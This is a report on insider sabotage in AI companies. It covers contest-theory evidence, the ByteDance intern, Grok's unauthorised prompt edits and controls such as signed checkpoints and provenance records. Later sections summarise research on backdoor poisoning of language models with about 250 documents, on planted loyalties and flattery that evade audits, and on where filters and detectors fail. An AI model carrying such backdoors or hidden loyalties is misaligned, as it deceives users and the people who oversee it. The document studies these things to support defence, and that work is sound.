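Danilov, Irlenbusch and Harbring (2019) tested the joint bonus in *Helping under a Combination of Team and Tournament Incentives*. They put 108 students in Cologne into groups of three, where each student could help or sabotage the other two by up to 40 units. The best performer won an individual prize of up to 12 euros. Each member also received a bonus of 0, 5 or 10 cents, depending on the version, for every unit the group produced. After more than an hour of practice, the students decided only once for each size of prize, so they could not build a working relationship.

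With the largest prize and no group bonus, students did an average of 9.49 more units of sabotage than help. A 5-cent bonus reduced that average to 0.03, although the model had predicted 6. Doubling the bonus made no further difference at that prize.

The average can be near zero even when some students sabotage, because other students' help can cancel it out. Without a group bonus, 63% of the students sabotaged at least once and never helped. The smaller bonus cut this to 22% and the larger one to 8%. This is good evidence that joint bonuses reduce sabotage, but someone who still sabotages a safety-critical system can do harm that a colleague's help doesn't undo.

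In other experiments, people worked less because they expected to be sabotaged. *Sabotage in Contests*, a survey by Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), describes three-person contests in which players sabotaged whoever was ahead before the final round. Players anticipated this and put in less effort early on to avoid taking the lead. In an experiment by Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm, people did real work and rated each other's results. They marked their rivals down, and the prospect of unfair marks discouraged them from working. An AI company would risk the same problem if it asked Team A to evaluate Team B's detector.

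People can also sabotage each other for status. Charness, Masclet and Villeval paid people a fixed wage and told them how they ranked, and some still spent money to damage other people's results. This suggests that equal bonuses would not end sabotage among researchers who care about their standing.

### Football, judo and one engineer at Microsoft

Outside the laboratory, most of the evidence comes from sport, where referees record the offences. In the mid-1990s Spanish football raised the reward for a win from two league points to three. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta compared league matches with another competition involving the same teams, whose rewards had not changed. Teams responded to the larger reward by fielding more attackers and defenders and committing more fouls. The fouls are reasonable evidence of sabotage, but the extra defenders may not be, because defending is a legitimate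 part of football.

Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter found that judo fighters committed more offences at the 2009 world championships than in 2007, after a 2009 rule change weakened penalties by letting fighters commit one minor offence without punishment. In British horse racing, Brown and Chowdhury found more interference between horses in handicap races, where better horses carry extra weight to make the race closer. This fits the model, since a small gain matters most when the contestants are level. It also suggests that a company should worry more about two evenly matched teams than about a contest with an obvious winner.

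The evidence from ordinary workplaces is much weaker. Drago and Garvey surveyed Australian employees and found that they helped each other less when promotion brought larger rewards. Tachibanaki and Takeuchi used a survey of 1,861 employees in five Japanese industries and found that pay for people in their thirties varied less in industries with more hawks. They concluded that firms were trying to prevent sabotage. But five industries is a small sample, and the relationship reversed for people in their forties. The researchers also identified hawks partly by whether they expected promotion, which measures ambition better than willingness to do harm.

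Chowdhury and Gürtler give one example from a technology company, Microsoft, which used to rank employees against each other. An engineer there reported that people "will openly sabotage other people's efforts". They did this by withholding information so that colleagues would not get ahead. This may have done serious damage, but it is closer to knowledge hiding than to corrupting someone's code, and it comes from one person's account.

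### How well the model fits AI teams

The model assumes that the first unit of sabotage costs almost nothing, so with costs of c·s²/2, every contest with a prize produces at least a little sabotage. But an engineer at an AI company who deletes even one of a rival team's files risks dismissal, a lawsuit and the loss of a career, and most engineers would also be ashamed. If those costs come to 2 or more per unit of sabotage in the van example, the penalty formula gives no sabotage. The model therefore doesn't show that every contest between AI teams leads to tampering.

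Ignoring a rival's question, however, takes very little effort and is hard to punish. The model therefore explains unhelpfulness better than it explains tampering, and the Australian survey and the Microsoft story both concern unhelpfulness. The model's most reliable lesson for AI companies is that large prizes for beating a colleague discourage the help that integration needs. Large prizes plausibly make tampering more tempting too, but that depends on how many engineers are close to considering it.

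The model doesn't cover some motives. Uber's milestone bonuses paid people for being fast rather than for beating colleagues. Chowdhury and Gürtler define sabotage as harm that brings the saboteur a material benefit. That would exclude revenge, such as acting on a grudge over computing resources, the motive reported in the ByteDance case. Even perfectly set bonuses would not rule out such grudges.

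AI teams' output is also hard to measure. If luck or bad tests double the spread of results, *g* falls from 0.02 to 0.01, and both effort and sabotage halve. Unreliable tests thus weaken the motives for both work and sabotage, but they also make sabotage harder to detect. Stewart's *Adverse selection and pay compression* cites a result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom that a plain salary is best when employers can't easily monitor part of a job. Helping another team connect its component is that kind of work. A plain salary would remove the cash prize, though Team A would still want to survive.

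In most companies the same teams deal with each other for years, which gives them reasons not to sabotage each other. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that people in experiments retaliate against saboteurs, and that the threat of retaliation deters sabotage. But retaliation can escalate, and Team B can only retaliate if it knows who harmed it. If it guesses wrong, it may punish people for an honest error in the shared labels. Harbring and Irlenbusch's students still sabotaged each other over thirty rounds together, and the benefits of talking had disappeared by the last round. The van company has created a last round by announcing that it will cut one team by the end of spring. It could soften the effect by promising the losing team's engineers places on the winning team.

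How an employer treats people may also affect sabotage. According to Chowdhury and Gürtler, an earlier experiment by Harbring and Irlenbusch, *Incentives in Tournaments with Endogenous Prize Selection* (2005), found more sabotage when the employer chose low prizes than when the experiment's rules imposed them. Engineers who feel cheated by management may sabotage the project in response.

### Shared rewards and shared damage

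Joint bonuses encourage *free riding*, leaving the work to others while sharing the reward. In the Cologne experiment with the 10-cent bonus and no individual prize, selfish students would have chosen 8 units of effort, while 24 would have been best for the group. They chose 17 on average, so they did free ride, but less than the theory predicts. Those groups had only three members, and a shared bonus gives each member less as the group grows. Suppose the van company sets aside 2 for every unit of joint output. If only the two detector teams share it, each receives 1, and sabotage falls to 2.5. If ten teams share the same money, each receives 0.2, and the two detector teams go back to 4.5 units of sabotage.

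A joint bonus is also shared among many people, so an engineer may receive only a tiny part of it, yet lose her job if her team loses. A companywide bonus or a grant of shares is therefore probably too weak to offset the threat of losing a job. A bonus tied to how well the detector and the braking software work together could be a stronger incentive, but it would require a good test of the combined system, like the integration rounds used for Olmo 3, and it might tempt both teams to exaggerate the results.

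Many AI teams also have a reason not to harm each other: they depend on each other's work. Team A and Team B are building alternatives, but a post-training team that damages a pre-training team's model damages its own starting material. If a share *h* of the harm comes back to the saboteur's own output, sabotage falls to W·g × (1 − h)/c, so with h = 0.5 it falls from 5 to 2.5. Similarly, interfering with a shared computing cluster would give a team little advantage if its own work was running there at the same time. The motive for sabotage is strongest between teams building the same thing, as Google's two laboratories were when both trained large language models.

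Outside competition can also help. According to Chowdhury and Gürtler, Chen showed that considering outside candidates for a promotion makes sabotage less useful, since an employee can sabotage colleagues but not outsiders. If the van company might buy a detector from a supplier, Team A gains less by ruining Team B's. But outside competition may also frighten both teams into hiding problems from management.

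Some remedies in this literature would hinder integration. Lazear proposed putting competitors in separate places to make it harder for them to interfere with each other. Gürtler, Münster and a colleague found that hiding who was ahead restored early effort in their experiments. Separating the van's detector teams and keeping their results secret might well prevent some sabotage, but it would also stop them from noticing that they measure distance from different points on the vehicle. The company can avoid much of this trade-off by giving Team A read-only access to Team B's training data.

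## Known cases of insider tampering in AI companies

The contest model explains why someone might sabotage a rival team, but very few accusations of sabotage inside AI companies have become public. In the best documented case, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, sued an intern who has since admitted part of what it accused him of. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, twice blamed Grok's behaviour on unauthorised changes to its instructions. In October 2026 American prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with secretly recording meetings. That accusation is serious, but it isn't one of sabotage, because recording a meeting doesn't make anyone's work perform worse.

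### The ByteDance intern

Tian Keyu, a student at Peking University, was an intern at ByteDance for three years and worked in its commercial technology department. On 5 November 2024 the company told its staff that he had written and altered code to attack his team's training jobs that June and July, because he was unhappy with how the team divided its resources. *實習生惡意攻擊且無悔意 字節跳動求償3600萬*, a Taiwanese report from 聯合新聞網, describes this notice and relays another news site's claim that the model's results kept rising and falling and that ByteDance's engineers could not find out why. If so, they had the same difficulty as Team B with its missing cyclists.

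ByteDance dismissed Tian in August and left his university to discipline him. The public heard about it only in October, when posts on Chinese social media claimed that an intern had planted malicious code in the company's training system and done millions of dollars of damage. ByteDance then confirmed the dismissal. But it called the rumours of 8,000 affected GPUs (the chips that train AI models) and losses of tens of millions of dollars "seriously exaggerated" (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'*). It said the intern had not affected its commercial projects, online business or large models.

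A company has good reasons to play down such damage in public but the opposite incentive in court, where ByteDance asked for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern Accused of AI Model Training* (Xu, 2024) reports that a court in Beijing's Haidian district accepted the case on 25 November. Legal experts cited by TechNode, which covers Chinese technology, thought the claim matched direct losses such as wasted computing power. The headline on Rogelberg's article, which says the intern caused $10 million in damages, is therefore probably wrong.

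Tian denied the accusation many times in 2024. A company insider told the business news service Yicai Global that Tian had blamed another intern and complained to the police that people were defaming him. The insider said ByteDance sued because Tian did not seem to understand how serious the matter was.

In early December, while the suit was pending, a paper with Tian as the first of five authors won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. The paper describes a way to generate an image in stages, from coarse to fine. It came from Peking University and the ByteDance department whose training jobs he had allegedly attacked. The award shows he was a talented researcher but has no bearing on whether he tampered with anything.

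### What the court decided and what Tian admits

The court found that Tian had broken his contract, ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan and took away all his wages, according to *挑战李飞飞*, IT之家's Chinese summary of his October 2026 interview with Bloomberg. Tian told Bloomberg he had been wrong to shut down a program another intern was running. He said he had wanted to free its computing power for other researchers, and described this as tit for tat. ByteDance did not comment.

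am730's *字節跳動實習生涉「模型投毒」被炒 創業估值兩億美元* gives a less flattering version of the interview, in which Tian thought other people's projects were worth less than his own and deliberately corrupted their training to get more computing power for himself. This Hong Kong article relies on two other outlets for Bloomberg's interview, so it deserves less weight. But in both versions, he stopped or spoiled a colleague's work to take its computing power.

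A program's owner will soon notice if someone shuts it down, but the code tampering that ByteDance alleged can spoil a training run for weeks while everyone looks for an honest mistake. Either could breach an intern's contract, and the reports don't say which account the court accepted. The court awarded ByteDance a sixteenth of what it had asked for. It may have thought the damage was small, or the company may have been unable to prove how much of the wasted computing was the intern's fault.

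Tian admits that he deliberately interfered with a colleague's work, so that much is reasonably certain. The hidden tampering with code is still ByteDance's allegation. The interference he admits counts as sabotage in the sense used here, even if he mainly wanted the computing power, because a saboteur usually harms a colleague to gain something else.

Tian has since started an AI company, which has raised nearly $30 million and which investors value at about $200 million. It employs ten people, including other former ByteDance staff. The risk of losing a career may deter sought-after researchers from sabotage less than one would expect. Tian's case is unusual, though, because few people accused of sabotage have just won a major prize.

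### Two unauthorised changes to Grok

Anyone who can edit a chatbot's *system prompt*, the written instructions that the company gives the model before each conversation, can change the answers every user gets without retraining the model. The change takes minutes and costs almost nothing.

In February 2025, users asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, who spread the most misinformation on the social network X. They found that the reasoning Grok displayed before its answer included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's co-founders, wrote on X that an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone to confirm it, believing it would help. He said xAI had removed it as soon as users pointed it out.

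If Babuschkin was right that the employee was trying to improve Grok, the change wasn't sabotage. He added that this person had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. That remark gives some indication of how xAI's leaders regarded a competitor's staff, but it doesn't explain why one employee could rewrite a public product's instructions.

The second change came three months later. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to questions about other subjects, such as baseball. Users noticed at once because Grok posted these replies publicly on X.

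xAI published a statement the next day. It said that someone had made an unauthorised modification to the instructions of Grok's reply bot at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which xAI said violated its policies and values. xAI already required a code review for changes to the instructions, meaning that somebody else had to look at them first, and the statement admitted that whoever made this one had circumvented the review. The company promised to:

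- publish Grok's instructions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could examine every change
- add checks to stop employees from changing the instructions without review
- set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock, in case automated systems missed them

The statement gives the time of the change to within minutes but does not name the person who made it, explain how they got round the review or give a motive. Musk had often posted about attacks on white South Africans, which led to a lot of speculation, but there is no public evidence of who was responsible. The person may have wanted to embarrass xAI, which would make the change sabotage. They may instead have sincerely wanted Grok to spread the message, which would resemble model subversion, although nobody retrained the model. xAI also investigated itself, and an unauthorised change by one person was a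 more comfortable explanation for the company than a decision by its leaders.

In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler in public replies. xAI blamed an update to its own code that had been active for 16 hours and had given the bot instructions it was not supposed to have. xAI called this a mistake and accused nobody of breaking the rules. Users could not have told from Grok's replies that xAI had authorised the July change but not the one in May.

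### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a small audio recorder behind a television in a conference room that executives used for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials. According to the *Los Angeles Times* article "Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI" (2026), the company said it used AI to identify who had put it there. OpenAI fired the employee and referred the matter to the FBI, which arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer, on 9 October.

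Prosecutors say surveillance footage shows Alfozan near the room several times, although he had no permission to enter it. On 5 October, a camera allegedly recorded him going in and checking behind the television, and security staff found a similar device in his bag later that day. These details come from the criminal complaint, as reported in National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*. The complaint's only charge, intercepting oral communications, carries up to five years in prison.

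The prosecutors have not settled on a motive. In an October filing quoted by The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, they wrote that the engineer might have wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government, or both. They pointed to his messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who was trying to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. They also said he had been about to leave the United States. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office was in contact with* reports that he had a one-way ticket to Riyadh dated three days after his arrest. His lawyers replied that he was applying for American citizenship and had an interview in November.

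Alfozan is accused of covertly collecting information, not of damaging OpenAI's models, data or code. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights (the models' parameters), source code or customer data. Prosecutors have not suggested that he was helping one team against another. The case is still a useful comparison because insiders who steal information and insiders who sabotage both rely on colleagues letting them move about freely. Several people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters, in a report carried by NDTV, that staff had been raising concerns about lax security there for years.

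The government's case has narrowed since October. Magistrate judge Alex Tse first ordered Alfozan held as a flight risk, but on 24 November agreed to release him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* reports that prosecutors had by then told the court they knew of no evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government.

At the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had recovered 540 recordings from one of Alfozan's devices, dozens of them allegedly of meetings at OpenAI, and had found trade-secret material on his computer. This is compatible with the earlier concession, since possessing such material doesn't prove that he stole it or meant to pass it on. The OpenAI recordings date from throughout September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026),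 a secondary account of the hearing, but prosecutors think he installed the recorder behind the television on about 28 September. If both claims are right, he must have made some of the recordings in another way.

Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. As of late November, jury selection was due to begin on 20 January 2027, though his lawyers planned to ask for a delay.

### Comparing the cases

| | ByteDance, 2024 | Grok, February 2025 | Grok, May 2025 | OpenAI, 2026 |
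|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Intern who could reach a colleague's training jobs | Employee who could edit live instructions | Unnamed person who got round the code review | Engineer who allegedly entered a room without permission |
| Motive | Grievance or dispute over computing power | To improve the answers, according to xAI | Unknown | Unsettled; prosecutors suggest his own business, a foreign government or both |
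| Discovery | ByteDance's method is not public; outsiders learned through rumours | Users saw the instruction | Users saw irrelevant political replies | Security staff found the recorder |
| Harm | Lost computing power and research time | Slanted answers until xAI reversed the change | Misleading public replies | Possible exposure of confidential discussions |
| Proof | Partial admission and a ruling for breach of contract | The company's account | The company's account | Charge not yet tried |

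Only the ByteDance case clearly involves one colleague harming another's work in a dispute over resources, which is roughly what the contest model describes. The model still fits only loosely, because Tian was not trying to beat a rival team for a prize set by management, and "tit for tat" suggests that he was also angry. The head of an unnamed Chinese AI institution, quoted by Yicai Global, thought the dispute was about technical direction as well as resources.

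Seniority seems to have mattered little. An intern could interfere with a training job, and an employee whom xAI considered new to its culture could change Grok's answers to the public. A company that monitored only its senior researchers would have missed both. The two Grok changes were easy to discover because so many people use Grok. If someone added a similar instruction to a model that only a few colleagues used, it might go unnoticed for months.

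Insider theft is much easier to prove than sabotage. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI technology. The indictment described seven categories of trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice, and NDTV reports that he took thousands of pages. Prosecutors could therefore show the jury what he had taken. A saboteur doesn't need to keep anything, so the damaged training run may be the only physical evidence.

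### Why nobody can calculate a rate

Sabotage may well be rare in AI companies. Most engineers have no wish to harm their colleagues, and those at the leading companies have a lot to lose. Alfozan had a salary of $385,000 and received $2.2 million in shares when he joined OpenAI, according to CBS News. But the public record, with one clear case and two ambiguous ones (the recorder doesn't count), would look much the same if sabotage were fairly common and companies seldom found it or talked about it.

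An act of sabotage has to pass through several stages before the public hears of it:

public cases = acts × share noticed × share recognised as deliberate × share made public

Suppose, for illustration, that victims notice half of all sabotage, recognise 40% of what they notice as deliberate and make a quarter of that public. The public would then hear of 5% of cases, so two public cases would imply about 40 acts. If the percentages were 90%, 80% and 70%, the public would hear of about half, and two public cases would imply about four acts. Nobody has measured the real percentages, but the known cases give reasons to think that each could be low.

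Insider tampering can be hard to notice. Failed experiments are so common that a team may not look for an attacker, and normal variation between training runs can hide a small loss of accuracy.

Even when a team finds the faulty code, intent is hard to recognise because the person who wrote it can say it was a mistake. Some colleagues might accept the explanation of a ByteDance intern who admits only to stopping a program to free computing power. Without a log showing who did what, the team may reasonably prefer the innocent explanation.

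Some cases of insider tampering may never become public. ByteDance said nothing publicly for two months after dismissing Tian, and spoke only after rumours had spread. If the insider's account is right, the company might never have sued if Tian had admitted his mistake early. Other employers may let someone resign, and a dispute that reaches court can end in a private settlement. Companies also have honest reasons for silence, such as protecting an employee whose guilt they can't prove.

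The formula also depends on every public accusation being true. A manager can blame a saboteur for a failed project to avoid admitting that it was badly run, so some of the counted cases may never have happened. xAI's account of the May incident would be a false accusation if the change had been authorised, though nobody has produced evidence that it was.

Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many people had the chance to commit such acts and for how long. Companies don't publish how many employees can alter training code or a chatbot's instructions. With so few cases, chance alone makes any estimate nearly useless. Even if every act became public and there had been exactly one, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number over a similar period would run from about 0.03 to 5.6, a roughly 200-fold difference.

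The known cases are also not a fair sample of how saboteurs behave. They became public because Grok wrote strange things to users, rumours spread on Chinese social media and a device sat behind a television. Careful saboteurs who did less conspicuous damage would be missing from the list, so these cases do not show that saboteurs are usually clumsy, junior or easy to catch.

Companies could produce a more useful number by counting every unauthorised change to their models, code or instructions, whatever the motive. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues propose something similar for security breaches by staff. Both Grok changes would count, though one was apparently well meant and nobody can explain the other. The total would still leave out changes nobody noticed, and most of the changes in it would probably be mistakes or shortcuts.

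## Controls on changes to code, data and model weights

A company that can't tell how often insiders tamper with its models can still make tampering harder to do and easier to trace. Most controls that do this also catch honest errors, which are probably far more common.

Suppose one of Team B's engineers has worked out why the team's detector misses cyclists at dusk. She wants to correct the labels on 4,000 scans, change a line of training code so that the detector learns more from them, and retrain it. These changes have to pass several controls before the new detector reaches a van.

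### From the request to the training run

*Least access* means giving people only the permissions their current job needs. The engineer can read the whole shared store but can write only to a working copy of the dusk scans, and that write permission expires after a week. Team A can read the copy but not alter it. This would stop a rival from quietly deleting cyclists from the data, or an intern from doing so by accident. However, someone has to update the permissions as people change jobs.

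*Two-person approval* requires a second authorised person to consent to each sensitive change. A colleague from Team B would understand the new labels but may share the engineer's assumptions. Someone from Team A might look harder for faults but benefits if the detector stays broken. A braking engineer has less at stake than either, and may also notice a mismatch between what the new labels mean and how the braking software uses them.

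The company's software has to block unreviewed changes, because a written policy may not be enough. In May 2025, someone changed Grok's instructions without a review, even though xAI required one. Each approval should cover only one exact version of the files, so that any later edit needs a new approval.

A *protected log* records who requested, approved and ran each change. People can add entries, but nobody on the project can edit or delete them. Banerjee and Aarne suggest storage that allows data to be written once and then only read. The log helps most when the facts are in dispute. In the ByteDance case, it might have settled whether the intern only stopped a colleague's program or also altered training code. But if several engineers share one login, the log can't show which of them made a change.

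When the training run starts, the company opens a *provenance record*, a tamper-evident account of which data, code and people produced the model. The new detector's record lists the version of the scans, the training code, the settings, the model that training started from and who approved each one. If someone finds more bad labels in June, the company can look up every detector trained on them.

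Banerjee and Aarne suggest that the record might ideally include the model's parameters and the batch of data at every training step, but they expect this to need too much storage. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so saving it at each of 100,000 steps would take 14 million gigabytes. They also point out that training is not exactly repeatable. An auditor who reruns it from the same record will probably get slightly different parameters, and may struggle to rule out foul play.

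### Detecting a swapped checkpoint

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a model's parameters. Banerjee and Aarne worry that attackers could replace an approved checkpoint with one they have trained themselves. The two files may have the same name and size, and nobody can tell them apart by looking at billions of numbers.

A *cryptographic hash* solves this problem. It is a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, while changing a single parameter gives a completely different one. For example, the widely used SHA-256 method turns "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 characters beginning 185f8db3. With today's computers, nobody can practically construct a second file with the same fingerprint.

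The company also protects its record of the correct fingerprint with a *digital signature*. The release team uses a secret key to compute a signature from the fingerprint. Every van has a matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot create one. Before loading a checkpoint, the van's computer calculates the file's fingerprint and checks it against the signature.

Suppose the release team signs the new detector on Monday, and on Wednesday someone replaces the file on the company's server. The fingerprints here are invented, and shortened to eight characters:

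| File | Fingerprint | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint that the release team signed on Monday | 7c1e90ab | Signature created |
| File on the server on Tuesday | 7c1e90ab | Matches, so the van loads it |
| File on the server on Wednesday | 19af3d52 | Does not match, so the van refuses it |

The check takes little time and can be done without understanding how the detector works. Banerjee and Aarne recommend repeating it while a model is in use. They consider it much harder to check a model during training, because the parameters keep changing and there is no fixed fingerprint to compare them with.

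A valid signature shows that the file has not changed since someone with the key signed it, but not that the approved change was honest. If a saboteur had removed cyclists from the training data in March, and the release team had unknowingly signed the resulting detector in April, every van would accept it. The signature would still help investigators, who would know that the fault got in before the signing and could concentrate on the data, the code and the approvals.

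### Releasing the detector in stages

In a *staged release*, the company first gives the new detector to a few vans with attentive safety drivers, and adds more only if it performs well. The early stages have to last long enough to reveal a problem. Suppose the new detector misses one cyclist in 1,000. The vans must meet about 3,000 cyclists for a 95% chance of seeing even one miss, which would take two vans a month if each met 50 a day. If the detector fails only in response to a hidden trigger, and that trigger never appears on the vans' routes, these stages will not reveal the fault.

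*Rollback* means returning to an earlier approved version. This is easy with written instructions, as xAI found when it removed the line an employee had added to Grok's instructions in February 2025. Rolling back a system made of several components takes more care. If the old detector measures distances from the bumper, but the braking engineers have since changed their software to expect distances from the scanner, restoring only the detector brings back a version of the original interface fault. The company should therefore keep, sign and restore sets of components that it has tested together. It also needs the provenance record to choose a safe version, since the previous detector may have learned from the same bad labels.

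### Why data is harder to check than code

A reviewer can read the engineer's one-line code change, ask what it does and test it. Her change to 4,000 data labels is harder to review, because each label may look reasonable by itself and their effect depends on what the detector learns from them together with millions of other scans. Language models learn from far more material, much of it written by strangers.

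A small number of poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input. It failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

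Souly and colleagues found that the success of a poisoning attack depended much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. They found the same when they fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests after a trigger, even with a hundred times as much clean data. Many people had assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made larger models harder to poison.

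Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the experiment by Souly and colleagues does not prove 250 documents could teach a leading model something complicated, such as stealing data. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic safety training, though in a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

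Even so, 250 documents are very hard to find by reading. Suppose a company has 100 million documents, of which 250 are bad, and its staff read 10,000 chosen at random. Each document has a 250 in 100,000,000 chance of being bad, or 0.0000025, so

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − 0.0000025)^10,000 ≈ 2.5%

They would have to read about 1.2 million documents for a 95% chance. At a minute each, that would take one person 20,000 hours, or roughly ten years of work.

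Automatic filters are much faster. Suppose a filter catches 99% of the bad documents and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. It would leave two or three bad documents, far fewer than the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed. But it would also flag a million good ones, so only about one flagged document in 4,000 would be bad. The company could discard every flagged document if it could spare 1% of its text. Banerjee and Aarne warn that many filters do well in small trials but remove too much good data at full scale. They also cite research in which a language model used as a filter missed poisoned examples even after the researchers told it what the attack was.

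They suggest testing the filters by adding known bad samples. If the van company's filter catches 95 of 100 deliberately mislabelled scans in February and only 60 in March, someone should find out why. The company has to remove the test samples before training.

Reading or filtering the data also can't reveal what is missing from it. If someone has deleted cyclists from the data, every remaining scan may be good. The company would do better to compare versions. If the data had 60,000 cyclists in February and 51,000 in March, the protected log should show who approved the change. Comparing versions makes a company's own data much easier to check than text from the internet, because reviewers can concentrate on the entries that changed.

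### What model audits and backdoor detectors find

If bad data gets through, the company can still check the finished model for backdoors. The largest public test of backdoor detectors came from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies. From 2020, teams tried to tell clean models from ones with planted backdoors, first in image recognition and later in other fields, including language.

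*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main methods for detecting backdoors. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast but becomes less effective as models grow. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the backdoor. It needs much more computing power but was arguably more successful.

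In a 2024 round on language models, the teams' top four detectors scored a perfect 1.0 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the test set had just 12 models, six of them clean. The organisers had also included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When they later tried the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the scores varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors had made little difference to detection.

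Several other findings matter to a company that suspects tampering:

- Clean models can have "natural" backdoors. A model that has only seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and a detector may flag this as an attack.
- A method that works for images often fails for language. Teams had to do a lot of new work for each field.
- Nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be certain that it has gone. A company that finds one may be safer retraining from an earlier clean checkpoint, if it has kept one.
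- The programme left models above seven billion parameters largely untested, and today's leading models are much larger.

Natural backdoors are especially important when teams distrust each other. An alarm about Team B's detector may only mean that its training scans were too alike, and it doesn't show that Team A tampered with the detector.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a newer scanner for language models of up to 14 billion parameters. It relies on the fact that poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The scanner gets a model to reproduce some of what it has memorised, then searches that text for phrases that capture an unusual amount of the model's attention or make its answers unusually predictable. Users do not need to know the trigger in advance, but they do need access to the model's parameters, and the scanner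 works best when the backdoor always produces the same response.

Microsoft reports that the scanner is effective and raises few false alarms, but its announcement gives no rates. Microsoft also warns that the scanner may miss some backdoors, such as those a developer plants to identify its own models. Even with a low false-alarm rate, most alarms could be false if poisoned models are rare. If one model in 1,000 is poisoned, and the scanner catches every poisoned model but wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones, only about one alarm in 51 would be real.

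Audits look for a wider range of hidden behaviour than detectors do. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. They had an AI agent investigate each model and make ten guesses about what was wrong with it. Using ordinary conversation, the agent guessed correctly in 35.5% of its attempts. This rose to 58.0% with the best tool, in which a second model wrote many varied passages for the suspect model to continue. The success rate with that tool was over 80% for some groups of models and much lower for others, depending on how the researchers had trained the behaviour in.

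Banerjee and Aarne expect auditors to find more when they can look inside a model, but this agent did better with the best conversational tools than with any tool that reads the model's internals. This may be partly because the agent was a small model that sometimes failed to use helpful evidence it had. A skilled human team might do better, though it could not examine 56 models with so little effort.

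Access to the training data seems to help more. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that auditors questioning a finished model missed a planted loyalty unless they knew whom it served. They also found that checks of the training data flagged poisoned examples, though less precisely as those examples made up a smaller share of the data. In the experiment that Policy Gradients described, auditors also succeeded when they had the data and the parameters. A good provenance record therefore helps auditors as well as investigators, because it identifies which data to examine.

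All these tools look for hidden behaviour, but someone who wants a rival's detector to lose has little reason to plant any. Comparing versions of the data and the detector's scores is likely to be more useful against that kind of sabotage than searching for triggers.

### What companies and standard-setters ask for

Companies have said more publicly about stopping people from copying models than about stopping people from changing them. In *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), OpenAI said that access to sensitive resources, including model weights, required approval from more than one person. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic announced a similar rule for access to weights. Its policy at the time did not require the Level 3 protections to stop theft by employees who already had access to systems that process the weights.

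These rules also help prevent tampering, because people without access to the weights can't replace them. But they may not apply to an engineer who edits labels or training code. xAI's promise to prevent unreviewed changes to Grok's instructions is closer to what the van company needs. Microsoft recommends combining several defences, including a secure process for building and releasing models, thorough testing, and monitoring after release. Outsiders can rarely check how well companies follow their own rules.

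Published standards have a similar gap. Banerjee and Aarne note that RAND, a research organisation, has a detailed framework for protecting model weights from theft, but they know of no equivalent for preventing tampering that defines security levels and gives concrete advice. They want NIST, the American standards agency, to write one. NIST has made a start with its 2024 guidance, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which tells developers to check data for signs of poisoning and tampering before training on it.

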